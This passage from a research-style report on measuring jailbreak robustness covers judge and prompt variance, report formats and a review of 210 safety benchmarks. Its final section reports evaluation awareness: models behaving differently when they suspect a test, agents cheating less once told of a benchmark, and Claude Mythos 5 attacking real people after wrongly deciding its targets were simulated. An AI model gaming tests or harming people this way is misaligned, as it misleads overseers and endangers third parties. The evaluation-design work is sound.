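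Messing then projected the error of 360 possible designs. Three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Using five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. This is good evidence for adding judges before repetitions when estimating a safety rate. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change their order. The responses also involve no attacks, so the pilot can't show how large V(model × attack) is.

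Anand did estimate the interaction between models and judges, though for the general quality of answers and not for refusal or resistance. With one judge and unlimited questions, G can't exceed

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × judge)]

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with a mixed panel of nine judges and 0.798 with six current ones. The choice of judges matters as much as their number. Judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so three versions of one company's model are not three independent judges.

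Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own, which has a 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a G of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. Asking judges to compare two answers directly raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986, but judges favoured whichever answer came first by 8.6 percentage points. For jailbreaks, direct comparison would also waste many verdicts on pairs of refusals.

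Another way to raise G is to keep only prompts that separate models well, as in the short item-response tests. But a prompt can separate models for the wrong reason, such as a judge's bias against one developer's style, and the selection would then favour such prompts.

A pilot can fail for mundane reasons. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated calls to the judges initially returned an exact copy of the first verdict, because the service that ran the judges had stored earlier answers. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand checked the identifiers attached to the responses. A pilot also needs many models, because V(model) is the hardest variance to estimate. Gringras used five, which was too few for a useful G.

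This planning helps only if the tester applies the same rules to every model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating what counts as success, giving every attack the same number of responses and checking the judge against human labels. For a ranking, those labels have to cover each model separately. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), adds that testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, so nobody can pick the number that gives the most striking result.

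### One number, a profile, a worst case or an index

The crossed test produces a large table of results, and there are several ways to condense it.

| Form of report | Claim it supports | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One average | How well a model resists attacks like those in the sample, taken together | An attack that nearly always works |
| Profile by attack and harm | Where a model is weak and what its developer should fix | A single ranking, and precision in each entry |
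| Worst case | How the model fares against the strongest attack that the testers found | How common that attack is, and how the model handles the others |
| Index weighted by a threat model | How much harm to expect from a stated group of attackers | Relevance to anyone who faces different attackers |

Model B, one of the two invented models from the start of the report, withholds harmful help 70% of the time under every attack. Model A does so 95% of the time, except in long conversations, where its rate drops to 20%. If a weighted index gives long conversations a share w of the total weight, A scores 95 − 75w and B scores 70, so A leads whenever w is below a third. A company whose product allows only short exchanges could therefore be right to choose A, and one that sells a companion chatbot could be right to choose B.

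An average attack success rate hides little when a model is vulnerable to every attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models. Every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half the time, and the average success rate was 78.8%. Some newer models had low averages even though a few attacks worked very well on them, and the paper warns that a single robustness score can hide such weaknesses.

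A profile shows those weaknesses but needs much more data. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which Maple and colleagues call a design study, used 24 prompts per hazard. With one response to each prompt, the measured success rate of an attack that truly succeeds 20% of the time would have a standard error of about eight percentage points for a single model and hazard. Many apparent strengths and weaknesses in such a profile would be due to chance.

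Chance tends to make a worst-case score too low. Suppose a model withholds help exactly 70% of the time under each of ten attacks, and a tester tries each attack on 50 prompts. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will be about 60% on average. The tester can remove this bias by trying the apparently strongest attack again on new prompts. Another option is to report the effort needed to find an attack, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

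A weighted index can take the form

expected harm = Σ (how often attackers try it × how often it succeeds × how severe the result is)

with one term for each combination of attack and harm. It is the only one of these reports that says what a score means for the world outside the test, but the frequencies are hard to know and don't stay fixed. Attackers abandon methods that stop working, so weights based on last year's attacks can reward a developer for blocking methods that few people still use. Severity causes trouble too, because a rare catastrophe may contribute less to the sum than a common nuisance, and many regulators would still care more about the catastrophe.

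Testers can publish the full table with margins of error so that readers can apply their own weights. Broad classes of attack are enough for this, and naming every attack would help attackers. Testers should also report capability, robustness and a developer's disclosure separately, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend. If these were combined, a company could raise its "safety score" by publishing more documents while its model remained just as easy to jailbreak.

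### What a review of 210 safety benchmarks recommends

Existing benchmarks are far from this. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, covering bias, toxicity and other harms as well as refusal and jailbreaks. It found that 81% test only predefined risks, as jailbreak tests with fixed prompts do. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

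Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% use a pass/fail rate as their main or only result. This rate gives an insult the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Most (68%) use single exchanges, so they provide little evidence about attacks that develop over a conversation.

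Among their ten recommendations, Yu and colleagues say benchmark makers should list the risks they leave out, state whose values define harm, and search for new failures with automated methods and outside testers. Makers should also justify their severity scales, report uncertainty, and combine failure rates with estimates of how often the tested situations arise in real use. The researchers illustrate how two systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed.

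They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. This is sensible for attacks the benchmark omits but doubtful as a general rule, because test prompts are often much harder than ordinary ones and most users never attempt a jailbreak. A benchmark's failure rate could therefore be far higher than the failure rate in everyday use, yet far lower than a determined attacker's success rate.

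Yu and colleagues want benchmark makers to lock and record every version of a test so that others can reproduce it, but also to keep revising the test as risks change. These aims conflict because a model that scores 80% on this year's attacks may have very different resistance from one that scored 80% on last year's. Benchmark makers could do what school examiners do and keep some secret prompts and attacks unchanged between editions, then use them to put scores from different editions on the same scale.

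### Models that suspect a test

A model may also respond differently because something suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and in late 2026 it is common. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts how often readings of the model's internal activity connect treating the situation as a test with a definite choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the system card quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema reasonably objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of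 the effect on behaviour.

Models from more than one company have this habit. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a phase of training that included no safety training. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by a Singapore laboratory that found the same ability in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

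Models may behave better when they detect a test, which would make their scores overstate their safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking models' stated suspicion that they are being tested to more refusals and higher safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness.

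The effect can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models' decisions in agent safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, and true and false descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also distinguishes between models that suspect a test of their abilities and those that suspect a test of their safety, and links suspicion of an ability test to compliance. A model may therefore help with a disguised harmful request that it would refuse if it suspected a safety test.

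There is some evidence that suspicion of being tested changes some models' scores more than others, so it may alter rankings in a way that a uniformly strict judge would not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The order stayed the same, but the gap doubled from 23 points to 46. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative, and it tested cheating by agents, not plain refusal or jailbreaks.

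Jailbreak tests are partly protected from this problem because the tester does what an attacker would do. If the attack prompt itself makes the model more likely to refuse, it will have the same effect when a real attacker sends it, so the score will carry over to real use. The score won't carry over if the model is reacting to a sign of testing outside the attack prompt, such as an empty conversation history or an implausible company name in the system prompt. A tester can check for this by changing those surroundings while keeping the attacks the same.

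OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes making the test setting realistic by replaying the openings of real, anonymised conversations and letting the new model continue them. Ordinary conversations will contain few serious attacks, so a jailbreak tester would have to add some, and the model could recognise the test from the added material.

Testers also need a rule for failures in which the model reasons that the situation isn't real. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions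 a simulation. The same rule suits jailbreak tests, because harmful instructions are just as usable if the model believed nobody would use them.

Testing conditions add one more term to the planning formula, V(model × condition)/C, where C is the number of conditions tried. Most benchmarks use only one condition, so they can't estimate V(model × condition). If that variance were 0.02 in the worked example, G for ten attacks, three judges and 200 prompts would be 0.55 rather than 0.76. Testing under two conditions would raise it to 0.64.
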